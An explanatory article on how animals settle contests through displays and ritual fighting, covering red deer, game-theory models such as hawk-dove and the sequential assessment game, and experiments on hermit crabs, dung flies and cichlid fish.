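# How displays of strength and ritual contests settle disputes without fighting

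## Why do most contests end without a serious fight?

Animals of the same species often compete for things they cannot share, such as food, mates or territory, and most of these disputes end without serious injury. Red deer stags are one of the best-studied cases. In the autumn breeding season, the rut, a stag tries to keep a group of females (hinds) to himself while other stags try to take them. When a challenger arrives, the two stags roar at each other. If neither gives way, they may walk side by side. Often one of them then leaves without fighting, giving up a chance to breed even though his antlers could have killed his rival.

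The usual explanation for why one stag left and the other let him go is that the displays gave both some idea of who would win a fight, so the likely loser could avoid a beating. Arnott and Elwood (2019) give this explanation in Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, but warn that biologists have demonstrated such assessment in fewer species than wildlife films suggest. Even the side-by-side walk is doubtful evidence of it. *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer, Dama dama* (2003), on a related species, reports no sign that males use the walk to show off their bodies or antlers. Even if the stags do know roughly who would win, that explains why the weaker one leaves, but not why the stronger one refrains from wounding a rival who may well come back.

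The zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock, who studied red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, told Hari Sridhar in a 2016 interview that the stags fought quite frequently, that the fights were dangerous, and that a stag did well to avoid them whenever he could. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979), in *The logical stag*, found that up to 6% of rutting stags suffer a permanent injury each year. Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The Functions of Antlers*, adds that about 25% are damaged in some way each rut, including broken antlers. He also cites a Polish moose population in which fights killed an average of 4% of bulls a year. At that rate, a bull that ruts for ten years has about one chance in three of dying in a fight. These are all rates per season, and a stag meets many rivals in a season, so most meetings can end harmlessly even though injury is a common risk.

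A *contest* is a direct dispute between two or more parties over something they cannot all have. *Escalation* is a move to a stage that involves more effort or risk, as when stags go from roaring to locking antlers. In a *ritual contest*, rivals settle the dispute through displays or limited combat that follow a regular form and involve less effort and risk than an all-out fight. *Fighting ability*, which biologists also call resource-holding potential or RHP, is a contestant's ability to win an all-out fight, apart from how much it wants the prize. *Resource value*, or V, is what winning is worth to a given contestant, which for animals ultimately means offspring. The *fallback outcome* (bargaining theorists say "disagreement point") is what each side gets if they reach no agreement, for example the expected result of a fight. A weak stag facing a strong one has a very poor fallback outcome,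 so it may well do better to walk away unhurt with nothing.

### The good of the species

Until the 1970s, the accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species. According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, the best-known proponent of this view, held that animals limit aggression towards their own kind so as not to endanger the species' survival. *Instinct and Aggression* (Schneirla, 1968) reports that Lorenz regarded mechanisms that inhibit fighting, chiefly ritual displays, as essential to survival.

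Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961), in *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, compared fights within a species to tournaments. Male rattlesnakes can kill each other with a single bite, but when they fight they push head against head until one briefly pins the other to the ground and then lets it go. He also described a film in which a fallow deer accidentally turned his hindquarters to his opponent, who waited for him to turn back before charging. He argued that deadly fights would seriously harm the species, since the loser is not necessarily a poor specimen and may simply be young.

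It is hard to see how such restraint could last if it benefited only the species. If every buck in a population waits for his opponent to turn around before attacking, a buck who does not wait will win fights he would otherwise have lost, father more fawns, and pass the habit on to some of them. The habit will spread even if the species is worse off for it. To prevent this, groups of restrained animals would have to outlast or outbreed other groups faster than the cheats multiply inside each group, a process biologists call group selection. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, did not rule out group selection, but they thought it effective only in rather special circumstances and unable by itself to explain restraint this elaborate and widespread. If they were right, restraint must somehow benefit the individual animal that shows it.

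The main idea of the article that George Price and John Maynard Smith wrote together was that the threat of retaliation keeps fights limited. Leimar and McNamara think this idea came from the theorists of nuclear war, although the article cites none of them. Price was not primarily a biologist, and he knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well. In 1968 he sent *Nature* a manuscript on antlers and combat, which Maynard Smith reviewed. The journal rejected it as too long, but Maynard Smith was impressed, and the two men eventually wrote their joint article.

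### Restraint that pays the individual

Maynard Smith and Price needed a test for whether a way of behaving could last, and they introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*: a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write E(S, T) for the average payoff, in offspring, to an animal that follows strategy S against an opponent that follows T. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

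- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that the newcomer does worse than the residents; or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that the newcomer does equally well while rare but falls behind once its followers begin to meet each other.

A deer doesn't need to calculate any of this. Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that in the animal theory "natural selection replaces reason". Animals with a more beneficial habit leave more young, so the habit becomes more common.

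Maynard Smith and Price then ran a computer simulation. Contestants could make safe, conventional moves or dangerous ones, each with a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. They gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for being seriously injured, with smaller adjustments for scratches and for time saved. The strategies included Hawk, which always fights dangerously; Mouse, which flees as soon as the opponent fights dangerously; and Retaliator, which fights conventionally unless the opponent fights dangerously, then does the same. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings of five strategies.

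Hawks did badly in a population of Hawks, averaging −19.5 points per contest, while a Mouse there averaged +19.5. Among Retaliators, a Hawk averaged −18.1, while Retaliators averaged 29 against each other. A buck who breaks the rules therefore gains nothing if his opponents hit back. A loser who retreats unhurt can compete again later.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was evolutionarily stable, but their own figures don't fully support this. Mouse and Retaliator each score 29 points whether they meet their own kind or each other, so Retaliator fails the condition for ties. They also calculated that once Mice make up more than 7% of the population, a strategy that occasionally probes for weakness replaces plain Retaliator. Leimar and McNamara note that other researchers soon questioned the numbers as well. But the case against group selection required only that selection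 on individuals could favour restraint over all-out fighting, whichever restrained strategy did best.

### The hawk-dove game

A simpler model makes the same point with arithmetic that fits on half a page. Writers often credit the hawk-dove game to the 1973 article, which strictly speaking did not use it. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each can expect (V − C)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two doves each get the prize half the time, and the model treats their displays as free. With V = 4 and C = 10 the payoffs are:

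| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

Doves in a population of only doves get an average payoff of 2, but a single hawk among them gets 4, so its descendants multiply. A population of hawks does not last either, because hawks average −3 against each other, while a lone dove gets 0 by running away.

So the population settles somewhere in between. If a share p of the animals are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, and a dove's is 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.4. Hawks do worse than doves above that share and better below it, so the population returns to it. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C, as long as V is smaller than C. The same result can arise if every animal plays hawk at random four times in ten, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. This strategy also meets the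 condition for ties, because it earns −1.2 against a pure hawk, where another hawk would earn −3, and 2.8 against a pure dove, where another dove would earn 2.

At this balance both animals are hawks in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, and those are the only fights. The other 84% end with a retreat or a harmless display, which agrees with what Lorenz and Eibl-Eibesfeldt observed. But the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 if nobody fought. Injuries account for the whole difference, since each fight reduces the pair's combined payoff by 10, or 5 per animal, and 16% of 5 is 0.8. Every animal would do better in a population of doves, but selection on individuals cannot keep the population all doves. The theory that restraint exists for the good of the species does not obviously explain this persistent loss.

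If the cost of injury, C, rises from 10 to 100, the stable share of hawks falls to 4% and fewer than one meeting in 600 becomes a fight. The high cost of injury may be partly why rattlesnakes wrestle instead of biting each other.

However, the model omits most of what the two stags were doing. Its contestants are identical, so no meeting has a likely loser. They also learn nothing about each other, so a dove's display only takes up time. Maynard Smith and Price had likewise given their simulated animals equal prowess and no memory of earlier contests. But they noted that an animal good at conventional fighting is probably good at dangerous fighting too, so a shoving match gives each rival some idea of how a real fight would go. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that contests between equals tend to produce mixed strategies, then asked what happens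 when rivals differ.

### When animals fight to the death

V and C also vary. The biologist Alan Grafen treats the cost of losing a fight as the future reproduction an animal gives up by fighting and losing instead of backing down. An animal with many breeding seasons ahead therefore has a lot to lose, while one with no future beyond the present contest has almost nothing to lose and little reason to hold back.

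In 1990, Enquist and Leimar worked out when fatal fighting can arise. In the notation of Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, the condition is Vo/V < 1 − r, where V is the value of the contested prize, Vo is the value of the animal's future apart from this contest, and r is the genetic relatedness of the rivals. For unrelated rivals r is zero, so the prize must be worth more than the rest of the animal's future. The hawk-dove game leads to the same condition. If the loser of a fight dies, the injury cost C is the loser's whole future, and once V exceeds C, hawk is the only stable strategy. With V = 12 and C = 10, a hawk averages 1 against another hawk, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk. All the animals therefore fight, even though they would average 6 each if they all played dove.

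In many fig wasp species, the males are wingless and mate inside the fig where they hatched, before the females fly away, so a male who backs down has nowhere else to look for a mate. Cook, Reuter and colleagues report in *Fighting in fig wasps* that armoured males in many of these species regularly fight to the death over females. Leimar and McNamara add that, across species, injuries are more severe where fewer females emerge in a fig, as expected if males fight harder when each mating is worth more.

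Species differ in many ways besides the number of females, so it helps to compare males within one species. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* (2014) compares two kinds of male in a worm that breeds inside dead insects. A male of the founding generation has few rivals, and by killing them he may get all the founding females to himself. When researchers paired such males, one killed the other in more than half of the pairs. Males of the kind that make up later generations hardly killed at all, and they would have to defeat many rivals for the same reward. The two kinds of male also develop differently, so their prospects may not be the whole explanation.

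Relatedness can prevent a fight even when the loser will never reproduce. In the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, a colony that has lost its queen raises a few new queens, all sisters, and only one survives. The later-born queens do not fight the first-born, and the workers eventually kill the later-born ones. Cronin and Monnin explain this by the risk that a fight would kill both queens, whereas a queen who gives way still has nieces and nephews through her sister. In their model, a later-born queen fights a full sister of equal strength only if the chance of both dying is below one in seven.

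Maynard Smith and Price recognized part of this in 1973. They found that Hawk was the best strategy for an animal that fights only one battle in its life, because retreat is then as bad for it as serious injury. Leimar and McNamara now think an animal's remaining prospects, rather than the threat of retaliation, mainly explain when dangerous fighting occurs.

Most stags are far from this extreme. A stag who leaves today may breed tomorrow or next year, so he has reason to avoid injury, and unlike the animals in the hawk-dove game, he is rarely an exact match for his rival. If both stags knew who would win, the weaker could leave at once and the stronger could keep the hinds without risking an eye. Both would do better than their fallback outcome. *Antler sparring in European Red Deer (Cervus Elaphus)* (Carr, 2017) suggests that ritual combat serves to establish which of the two would win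 an actual fight. But neither stag can see the result in advance, and each would gain if the other overestimated him. When can rivals act on the likely result of a fight without fighting?

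## What decides who wins and who gives way?

In the hawk-dove game, both animals are equally strong and want the prize equally, which is seldom true of real rivals. In *Assessment strategy and the evolution of fighting behaviour* (1974), the British zoologist Geoff Parker called fighting ability "resource holding power" (now usually "resource holding potential") to distinguish it from an animal's motivation to continue. A large crab that has just eaten may leave a scrap of food to a small, starving one, and anyone who saw only the outcome could mistake the small crab for the better fighter.

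Two years later, Maynard Smith and Parker listed three ways in which rivals can differ. One animal may be the better fighter because of its size, its weapons or a better position. One may have more to gain or lose, as when the owner of a territory has already built a nest there. Or the rivals may differ in a way that affects neither their chances of winning a fight nor what they stand to gain or lose, such as who arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference is completely irrelevant, but they showed that even an irrelevant one could settle a contest. Ownership and small differences in strength or value can therefore settle contests too.

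### When is a fight worth the risk?

Suppose a contestant would win a fight with probability p. As before, winning brings V, losing costs C, and leaving brings nothing. Against a rival who will fight back, it pays to fight if

pV − (1 − p)C > 0, which is the same as p > C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 10/14, or about 0.71. Two evenly matched rivals each have a 50% chance, so neither should fight an opponent that is ready to fight back. Each may still threaten in the hope that the other leaves, which is why the hawk-dove game settles at 40% hawks instead of none. If one rival has an 80% chance, it can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 from fighting, while the weaker rival can expect −7.2 and does best to leave at once.

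With V = 20, the threshold falls to 0.33. Evenly matched rivals can now each expect an average gain of 5 from fighting and 0 from leaving, so both fight, even though they agree exactly on the odds. Both animals also fight in any other pair where the weaker one has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. When rivals value the prize equally and would lose the same amount from injury, agreement about strength prevents a fight only if the prize is worth less than the loss from injury, or if one rival is much stronger.

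Animals can rarely divide the prize, although half would be worth 10 to each rival, twice as much as a fight. *The role of skill in animal contests* (Briffa and Lane, 2017) describes a contest as a conflict over a single resource that is usually indivisible, though it cites a dung-rolling beetle in which evenly matched rivals sometimes share a ball of food. Nor can a stag compensate his rival for leaving. Letting chance decide would also give each rival 10 on average, but the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result, because a fight worth 5 is better than nothing.

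### The assessor strategy

Now add a third strategy to the hawk-dove game. An assessor plays hawk if it is the stronger of the two animals and dove if it is the weaker. Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, call this strategy "Conditional Hawk" and credit Maynard Smith and Parker's work with establishing that it beats both of the others. To see why, suppose that both animals can see who is stronger, that the stronger always wins a fight, and that every animal is the stronger one in half of its meetings. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are:

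| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| an assessor | 2 | 3 | 2 |

An assessor among hawks fights only when it would win, so it averages 2 while the hawks average −3. Among doves, it takes the whole prize when it is stronger and displays as they do when it is weaker, so it averages 3 and they average 2. In the stable mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves, it averages 2.6, while hawks and doves each average 1.2. Once assessors are common, neither hawks nor doves can spread again, because both do worse against assessors than assessors do against each other.

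Assessors never fight each other, so they average a payoff of 2, the same as a population of doves. In the original game, injuries reduced the average payoff by 0.8, and selection on individuals could not remove that loss. It can when strength is visible, because the weaker animal then does better by leaving.

The result depends on the payoffs, however. Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the stronger animal wins only 60% of fights. Assessors average 10 against each other. A hawk among them gets 20 when it is stronger and an average of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 when it is weaker. Its overall average is 11, so hawks spread.

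Strength is also not always easy to see. Grewal and colleagues point out that animals can raise their hair or feathers to look bigger, and that health and nutrition affect fighting ability. A stag who could beat a younger rival early in the rut may lose to him after weeks of guarding hinds and eating little.

A rule that the stronger animal retreats can also be stable. Suppose the stronger animal wins 60% of fights, the prize is worth 4, and losing a fight counts as −10. If everyone else follows the rule, a strong animal that breaks it meets a weaker one that is ready to fight. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so it does better to retreat. Maynard Smith and Parker called such rules "paradoxical" and thought them unlikely in nature, though they could not rule them out.

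*Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Parker and Rubenstein, 1981) gave a further reason to expect the common-sense rule, under which the animal with less ability, or less to gain, gives way. The paper analysed the war of attrition, a contest won by the animal that persists longer. As long as every animal obeys the rule, none finds out how long the favoured animal would really hold out, so selection does not maintain its persistence. But animals occasionally fight when they should retreat, and selection then adjusts persistence to a level at which only the common-sense rule is stable.

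Retreat is harder to explain in animals that are weak all their lives. In the assessor game above, every animal was the stronger one equally often, so it lost little by retreating from a single meeting. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that where reproduction depends heavily on winning contests, selection will not favour respecting a difference that always makes the same animal lose. A male who will never be the larger one gains nothing by giving way every time.

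### A weak rival who wants the prize more

Often one rival is stronger and the other has more to gain. Hammerstein (1979) analyzed such contests in *The role of asymmetries in animal contests*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1981. He defined a contestant's role by all its differences from the rival taken together, so a small owner and a large owner, for example, are in different roles and may behave differently.

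The threshold formula also applies to a weak but hungry animal. Suppose the food is worth 40 units to the hungry animal and 4 to its well-fed rival, and an injury would do either one 10 units of harm. The hungry animal should fight if its chance of winning is above 10/50, or 20%. The well-fed one needs a chance above 71%. If the well-fed animal is stronger and would win 70% of the time, it should still leave the food to the weaker one. If it would win 85% of the time, the hungry animal should leave. If its chance of winning is between 71% and 80%, both should fight, again even though they agree on the odds.

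Parker and Rubenstein found a simpler rule for the war of attrition. Each animal loses something at a rate K as the contest goes on, and a weaker animal may lose it faster. Dividing the value of the prize, V, by K gives the time an animal can persist before its losses exceed that value. If the prize is worth 12 to a weak animal that loses 3 a minute, it can last four minutes. A stronger rival that loses only 2 a minute but values the prize at 4 can last two. The animal with the larger V/K, here the weaker one, should stay, and the other should leave straight away. Parker and Rubenstein found this to be the only stable rule if the animals judge their roles almost perfectly. They also found that when the two roles are very similar, selection for the ability to tell them apart is weak. Closely matched animals may therefore be poor at judging which should leave.

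### Testing strength and value separately

Hermit crabs are convenient for testing these ideas because experimenters can change the prize. The crabs live in empty snail shells, and a crab in a poor shell may attack another crab for its shell. The defender withdraws inside while the attacker raps its own shell against the defender's in repeated bouts. If the attacker succeeds, the defender comes out and gives up its shell.

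Gherardi (2006) varied body size separately from shell size and quality in the hermit crab *Pagurus longicarpus*. In one experiment, she took dominant and subordinate crabs of the same size category, in 26 groups, and made them exchange good shells for poor ones or the reverse. She then reunited the original groups and watched them for another ten minutes. The crabs' fighting behaviour changed with their shells, and those in poor shells were more willing to start and escalate fights.

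They attacked any crab in the group, though, whether its shell was good or bad, and fights did not last longer when more was at stake. Gherardi concluded that these crabs may be unable to judge the shells around them and may decide based only on their own. If so, their motivation reflects how much they need a better shell, and an observer can infer little from it about what they would gain from this particular one.

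Other hermit crab experiments suggest that the contested shell matters too. Arnott and Elwood (2007), in *Fighting for shells*, studied contests in which a crab had private information about the shell's value, and found that this affected both the displays before the fight and the fighting itself. Chatfield and Briffa (2025), in *The color of combat*, varied how strongly each crab's shell stood out against the seabed. They expected the colour of the defender's shell to affect its value to the attacker, and the colour of the attacker's own shell to affect the risk of being seen by a predator, since the attacker moves about while rapping. Attackers fought most vigorously, and were most likely to win, when both shells stood out. The value of the shell and the danger of fighting for it therefore seem to affect how much an advantage in strength helps.

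A male dung fly often attacks another male, the owner, to take the female he is holding. In *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker (1981) found that the larger the owner was relative to the attacker, the sooner the attacker gave up. Struggles between two small males lasted about as long as those between two large ones, which suggests that relative size mattered more than absolute size. Owners probably also held on longer when they were large relative to the attacker, though the study did not prove this.

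In the same flies, ability is hard to separate from value. Attackers persisted longer, and succeeded more often, when the female was large compared with her owner. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker counted her size as part of the owner's fighting ability, but the result could also mean that attackers wanted large females more.

An injury can also change both an animal's fighting ability and how much the prize is worth to it. A male fiddler crab that loses its large claw can grow a new one. In *A farewell to arms*, Callander, Bolton and colleagues found that males with regrown claws fought harder over burrows. This makes sense if these males would struggle to win another burrow, because the one at stake is then worth more to them.

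### Daring

In 1986 George Barlow and two colleagues proposed a third factor, daring, after studying Midas cichlids, a freshwater fish. Daring is an animal's readiness to start or escalate a fight when the rivals are otherwise equal. Unlike motivation, which changes with the value of the prize, daring is supposed to be a lasting trait of the individual.

Researchers usually measure a similar trait, boldness, outside fights. They may lift a hermit crab out of the water so that it withdraws into its shell, put it back, and time how long it takes to come out. *Boldness is not associated with dynamic performance capacity in hermit crabs* found no association between this measure and the crabs' physical performance, so boldness is apparently not just a by-product of being fit. In swimming crabs, *Differences in Agonistic Behavior and Energy Metabolism* reports that fights involving bold individuals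 were longer and more intense. Neither result establishes that daring decides who wins. But if daring varies between animals of the same size and hunger, a rival that knows its opponent's size and hunger will still sometimes misjudge how far that opponent will go.

### What makes a good fighter?

Biologists usually measure fighting ability by body size, weapon size, strength or stamina. *Winners and losers*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Vieira and Peixoto, statistically pooled many studies of the traits that predict winning in contests between arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. Citing it, Briffa and Lane say that the importance of each trait varies between species, and that it is still unclear whether any general trait separates winners from losers. Even within a species, size can be an unreliable measure of fighting ability. Swordtail fish that are badly fed when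 young can catch up in size by growing for longer, but they become slower swimmers and worse fighters.

Briffa and Lane think biologists have neglected skill. They define vigour as how fast and how intensely an animal performs a fighting move, and skill as how well it performs the move and whether it chooses the right one. In *Motor pattern during fights in the hermit crab Pagurus bernhardus* (2017), Briffa and Fortescue measured how far attacking crabs moved their shells with each rap. Winning attackers moved their shells a shorter distance than those that failed, and crabs that moved them less also rapped more vigorously. Over the course of a fight, the distance shrank for winners and grew for losers.

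Wasted movement may have tired the losers, but they may equally have been clumsy because they were tired. Briffa and Lane accept that fatigue reduces skill, and note that in three-round boxing matches both winners and losers landed a smaller share of their punches as the match went on. *The role of spatial accuracy and precision in hermit crab contests* later found that attackers were more likely to win if they hit the right part of the defender's shell, a result that is harder to explain by wasted effort alone.

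Skill might also explain some upsets. In Live Science's *Skilled Animal Fighters May Have an Edge in Brawls*, Robert Elwood observes that the smaller or weaker animal often wins when rivals are nearly equal in size or strength. Researchers, he says, have tended to dismiss this as experimental error. If skill is the reason, two animals can compare their bodies accurately and still be wrong about who would win. Briffa and Lane distinguish skill from technique, as a judo coach distinguishes a throw that works on a resisting opponent from one practised on a willing partner. A rival can see an animal's size from a distance, but may have to grapple with it to discover how well it fights.

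## How can rivals find out who is stronger during a contest?

Assessors, the most successful animals in the previous section's game, knew before each meeting whether they were stronger than their rival. Real rivals are often strangers. They usually start a fight knowing very little about each other's ability (Daigle, 2001, *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid*). They have to learn from the contest itself, where every roar, shove or bite takes energy or risks an injury. An animal that quits too early gives up prizes it could have won, but staying too long wastes energy and risks injury in a fight it was going to lose anyway.

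Parker argued in 1974 that the safe moves in a contest would evolve into a test of relative strength, and that rivals too similar for the test to separate might go on to fight dangerously. But Leimar and McNamara point out that Parker did not say how an animal would carry out the test. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar proposed a way in 1983 with a model called the *sequential assessment game*. In the model, each round of a contest gives contestants imprecise information about their relative fighting ability, and a contestant quits when its estimate of its own relative ability falls too low. Contestants use *mutual assessment*, meaning they decide when to quit by comparing their own fighting ability with their rival's.

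### One round at a time

Let θ (the Greek letter theta) stand for an animal's fighting ability minus its rival's. If θ is 0.5 for one animal, it is −0.5 for the other, and neither of them knows the number. A round might be one shove or one beat of a fish's tail. In each round, each animal does the following:

1. It gets a reading of θ, which is the true value plus a random error. The error is as likely to be too high as too low.
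2. It averages the new reading with all its earlier ones.
3. It pays the cost of the round in time, energy or injuries.
4. It compares its average with a limit for that round, called the switching line. If the average is below the line, the animal leaves and its rival gets the prize. Otherwise it stays for another round.

The reading in round i is xᵢ = θ + eᵢ, where θ is the true value and eᵢ is the error. The animal quits after round n if its average reading so far, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, is below the threshold Sₙ.

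A shoving match measures relative strength (θ) directly, because how far each animal moves depends on the strength of both. With a display, an animal has to compare what it sees or hears with what it knows about itself. In both cases only the loser can end the contest. An animal that is already sure it is stronger has to carry on until its rival reaches the same conclusion, though Daigle adds that the stronger animal may speed this up by fighting harder.

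The switching line starts far below zero and rises towards zero over the rounds, so an animal tolerates a very bad average at first but leaves over a mildly bad one later. To see why, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1, meaning that about two thirds of readings fall within 1 of the true value. After one round, an animal exactly as strong as its rival has a 16% chance of an average below −1, and an animal that is stronger by 0.5 still has a 7% chance. If animals left at that point, they would often abandon contests they could have won, just to avoid another round.

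After 16 rounds, most of the errors have cancelled out, and the standard deviation of the average is only 0.25. An animal as strong as its rival has about one chance in 30,000 of getting an average below −1, so an animal with an average that low is almost certainly the weaker one. More readings are unlikely to change its mind. A seventeenth reading would take at least as much effort as the second did, but it would make up only one seventeenth of the average instead of half.

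Franz, van der Post and colleagues, in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, built a simulation on this model, also with a standard deviation of 1. Their animals add up the readings instead of averaging them, and leave when the total passes a fixed limit. This comes to much the same thing, because a fixed limit on the total is a rising line for the average. If the limit is −3, for example, the line for the average is at −3 after one round, −1.5 after two and −1 after three. An unlucky or weak animal might have the following contest:

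| Round | Reading | Total | Average | Line | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.40 | −3.00 | stay |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.55 | −1.50 | stay |
| 3 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.67 | −1.00 | stay |
| 4 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −0.88 | −0.75 | leave |

The animal stayed with an average of −1.40 after the first round and left with a better one, −0.88, after the fourth.

Natural selection should bring the line to an evolutionarily stable height. An animal with a lower line than the rest of the population wins more prizes but wastes more effort on stronger rivals, while one with a higher line saves that effort but gives up against rivals it could have beaten.

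How much evidence an animal should need before giving up also depends on the value of the prize. In their model, Franz and colleagues let this threshold evolve for 5,000 generations at different prize values. When the prize was worth more, and the animals competed for it instead of taking turns, they evolved to need more evidence before giving up. Their fights were longer, and the stronger animal was more likely to win. In the forerunner of this model, Parker and Rubenstein found that selection favours short contests when the losses from fighting are large relative to the value of the prize, when rivals learn a lot from each round, and when they differ greatly in ability.

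### How many rounds does it take?

The number of rounds needed for a reliable answer depends heavily on how different the rivals are. If the error in one reading has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the average favours the wrong animal after n rounds is Φ(−θ√n), where θ is the stronger animal's advantage and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For two values of θ this gives:

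| Rounds | Chance of the wrong answer, θ = 0.5 | Chance of the wrong answer, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 4 | 16% | 42% |
| 16 | 2% | 34% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 16% |
| 400 | almost 0 | 2% |

With θ = 0.5, an animal is wrong only 2% of the time after sixteen rounds. With θ = 0.1, it is still wrong about a third of the time after sixteen rounds and needs about 400 to reduce its error to 2%. A difference one-fifth as large therefore takes twenty-five times as many rounds to detect as reliably. Two stags of nearly equal strength would be exhausted long before they found out which was stronger.

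In practice no animal waits for 2%, because the contest ends at the switching line first. Suppose again that each animal leaves when its total reaches −3 and, for simplicity, that every reading counts as much for one rival as against the other. The average length of the contest and each animal's chance of winning then follow in each case from the standard approximation for this kind of random walk. With θ = 1, the contest lasts about four rounds, and the stronger animal practically always wins. With θ = 0.5, it lasts about seven rounds, and the weaker animal wins about 3% of the time. With θ = 0.1, it lasts about twelve rounds, and the weaker animal wins about a third of the time.

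Close matches last longest, so they take the most effort and carry the most danger. If every round carries a 2% risk of serious injury, four rounds carry a risk of about 8% and twelve rounds a risk of about 22%. Daigle concludes that an animal spends more effort and runs more risk against an equal than against a stronger rival, because the stronger rival soon convinces it to leave.

The extra rounds in a close match also improve accuracy only a little. If both animals held out until −6 instead of −3, the contest with θ = 0.1 would last about 38 rounds instead of twelve, and the weaker animal would still win about one time in five. Skill therefore isn't needed to explain Elwood's observation that the smaller or weaker animal often wins when rivals are nearly equal. Errors in the readings would produce such upsets even if size measured fighting ability perfectly.

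In a wide range of animals, fights are shorter when the rivals differ more in size, but this supports the sequential assessment game less than it may seem to. Taylor and Hasson suggest that similar rivals may have long, costly fights either because small differences take more sampling to detect, as in the game, or because both animals are more likely to think they are the stronger one and choose the costly tactics of an expected winner. Arnott and Elwood explain in Scientific American that the pattern can appear even if the loser learns nothing about its opponent. Researchers can test the game better by observing what the animals do during the fight.

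### Why displays come before wrestling

In the original game, the animals repeat a single kind of behaviour, but real contests usually involve several. Red deer stags, for example, roar, then walk in parallel, then lock antlers. In 1990, Enquist, Leimar and colleagues extended the game so that animals could choose between behaviours that differ in how tiring or dangerous they are and in how accurately they show which rival is stronger. In the extended game, animals start with easier, safer behaviours that give only a rough comparison, and move on to more demanding, more accurate ones if the contest is still unsettled.

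Suppose a display takes 1 unit of effort and gives a reading with a standard deviation of 2, while a round of wrestling takes 10 units and gives a reading with a standard deviation of 0.5. If θ is 4, a single display favours the wrong animal only 2% of the time, so putting ten times as much effort into a round of wrestling would be a waste. If θ is 1, the rivals would need sixteen displays, taking 16 units of effort, to match the accuracy of one round of wrestling, which takes 10.

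The animals don't know θ, the difference in their strength, so they do best to start with displays. Many rivals are so unequal that displays settle the contest. If several displays haven't settled it, θ is probably small and wrestling becomes the better choice. These rivals have a reason to escalate only because they learn more from wrestling, for the energy and risk involved, than from displays.

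The extended game leads to several predictions about how fights unfold:

- A fight should fall into distinct phases, each with its own kind of behaviour and each costlier than the one before.
- Within a phase, the animals should repeat a behaviour at a constant rate. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, stress this point: fights should get more intense from one phase to the next, but not in the middle of a phase.
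- The division into phases should not depend on how well matched the rivals are, since they don't know that when they start. Badly matched pairs should go through the same phases in the same order as other pairs, but stop sooner.

The evolution of weapons fits the idea that safer tests of strength are worth having. According to work by Douglas Emlen that Leimar and McNamara cite, animal weapons tend to start out small and very dangerous, like short, sharp horns or fangs. Later versions are larger and more elaborate, and rivals use them for display, head-butting and pushing. Leimar and McNamara add that this has not happened where contests are truly dangerous. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps are still good at killing, as one would expect in animals that have few prospects if they lose.

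### Do fish fight like this?

Researchers have compared the model with fights in several kinds of animals, including fish, spiders, crickets, amphibians and caddisfly larvae. The best-known tests use the dwarf cichlid *Nannacara anomala*, a small freshwater fish. The males fight for rank, and their fights follow a regular order. They first display side-on to each other, then beat their tails, each pushing water against the other. If neither gives up, they wrestle with their mouths.

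Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, paired males that clearly differed in weight. Weight predicted the winner very well. The smaller the difference in weight, the longer the fish fought and the more likely they were to go from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Both results agree with the model, but the change to mouth wrestling is more informative because it concerns what the fish did, not only how long they fought.

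Enquist, Leimar and colleagues then compared the extended game with data from experimental contests between males of the same species. Leimar and McNamara report that the two agreed qualitatively, particularly in how the fights divided into phases. Fights began with less demanding and less informative displays, and more demanding and informative behaviour appeared later, in longer fights between males of similar ability.

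One of the model's inventors called its match with the fish's behaviour "qualitative", which is fair. The fish behaved in the predicted order, but that does not show that the model correctly predicted the number of tail beats. The order alone is also not very strong evidence of assessment, because a fish that was only trying to get rid of its rival with as little effort as possible might also begin with the least tiring behaviour.

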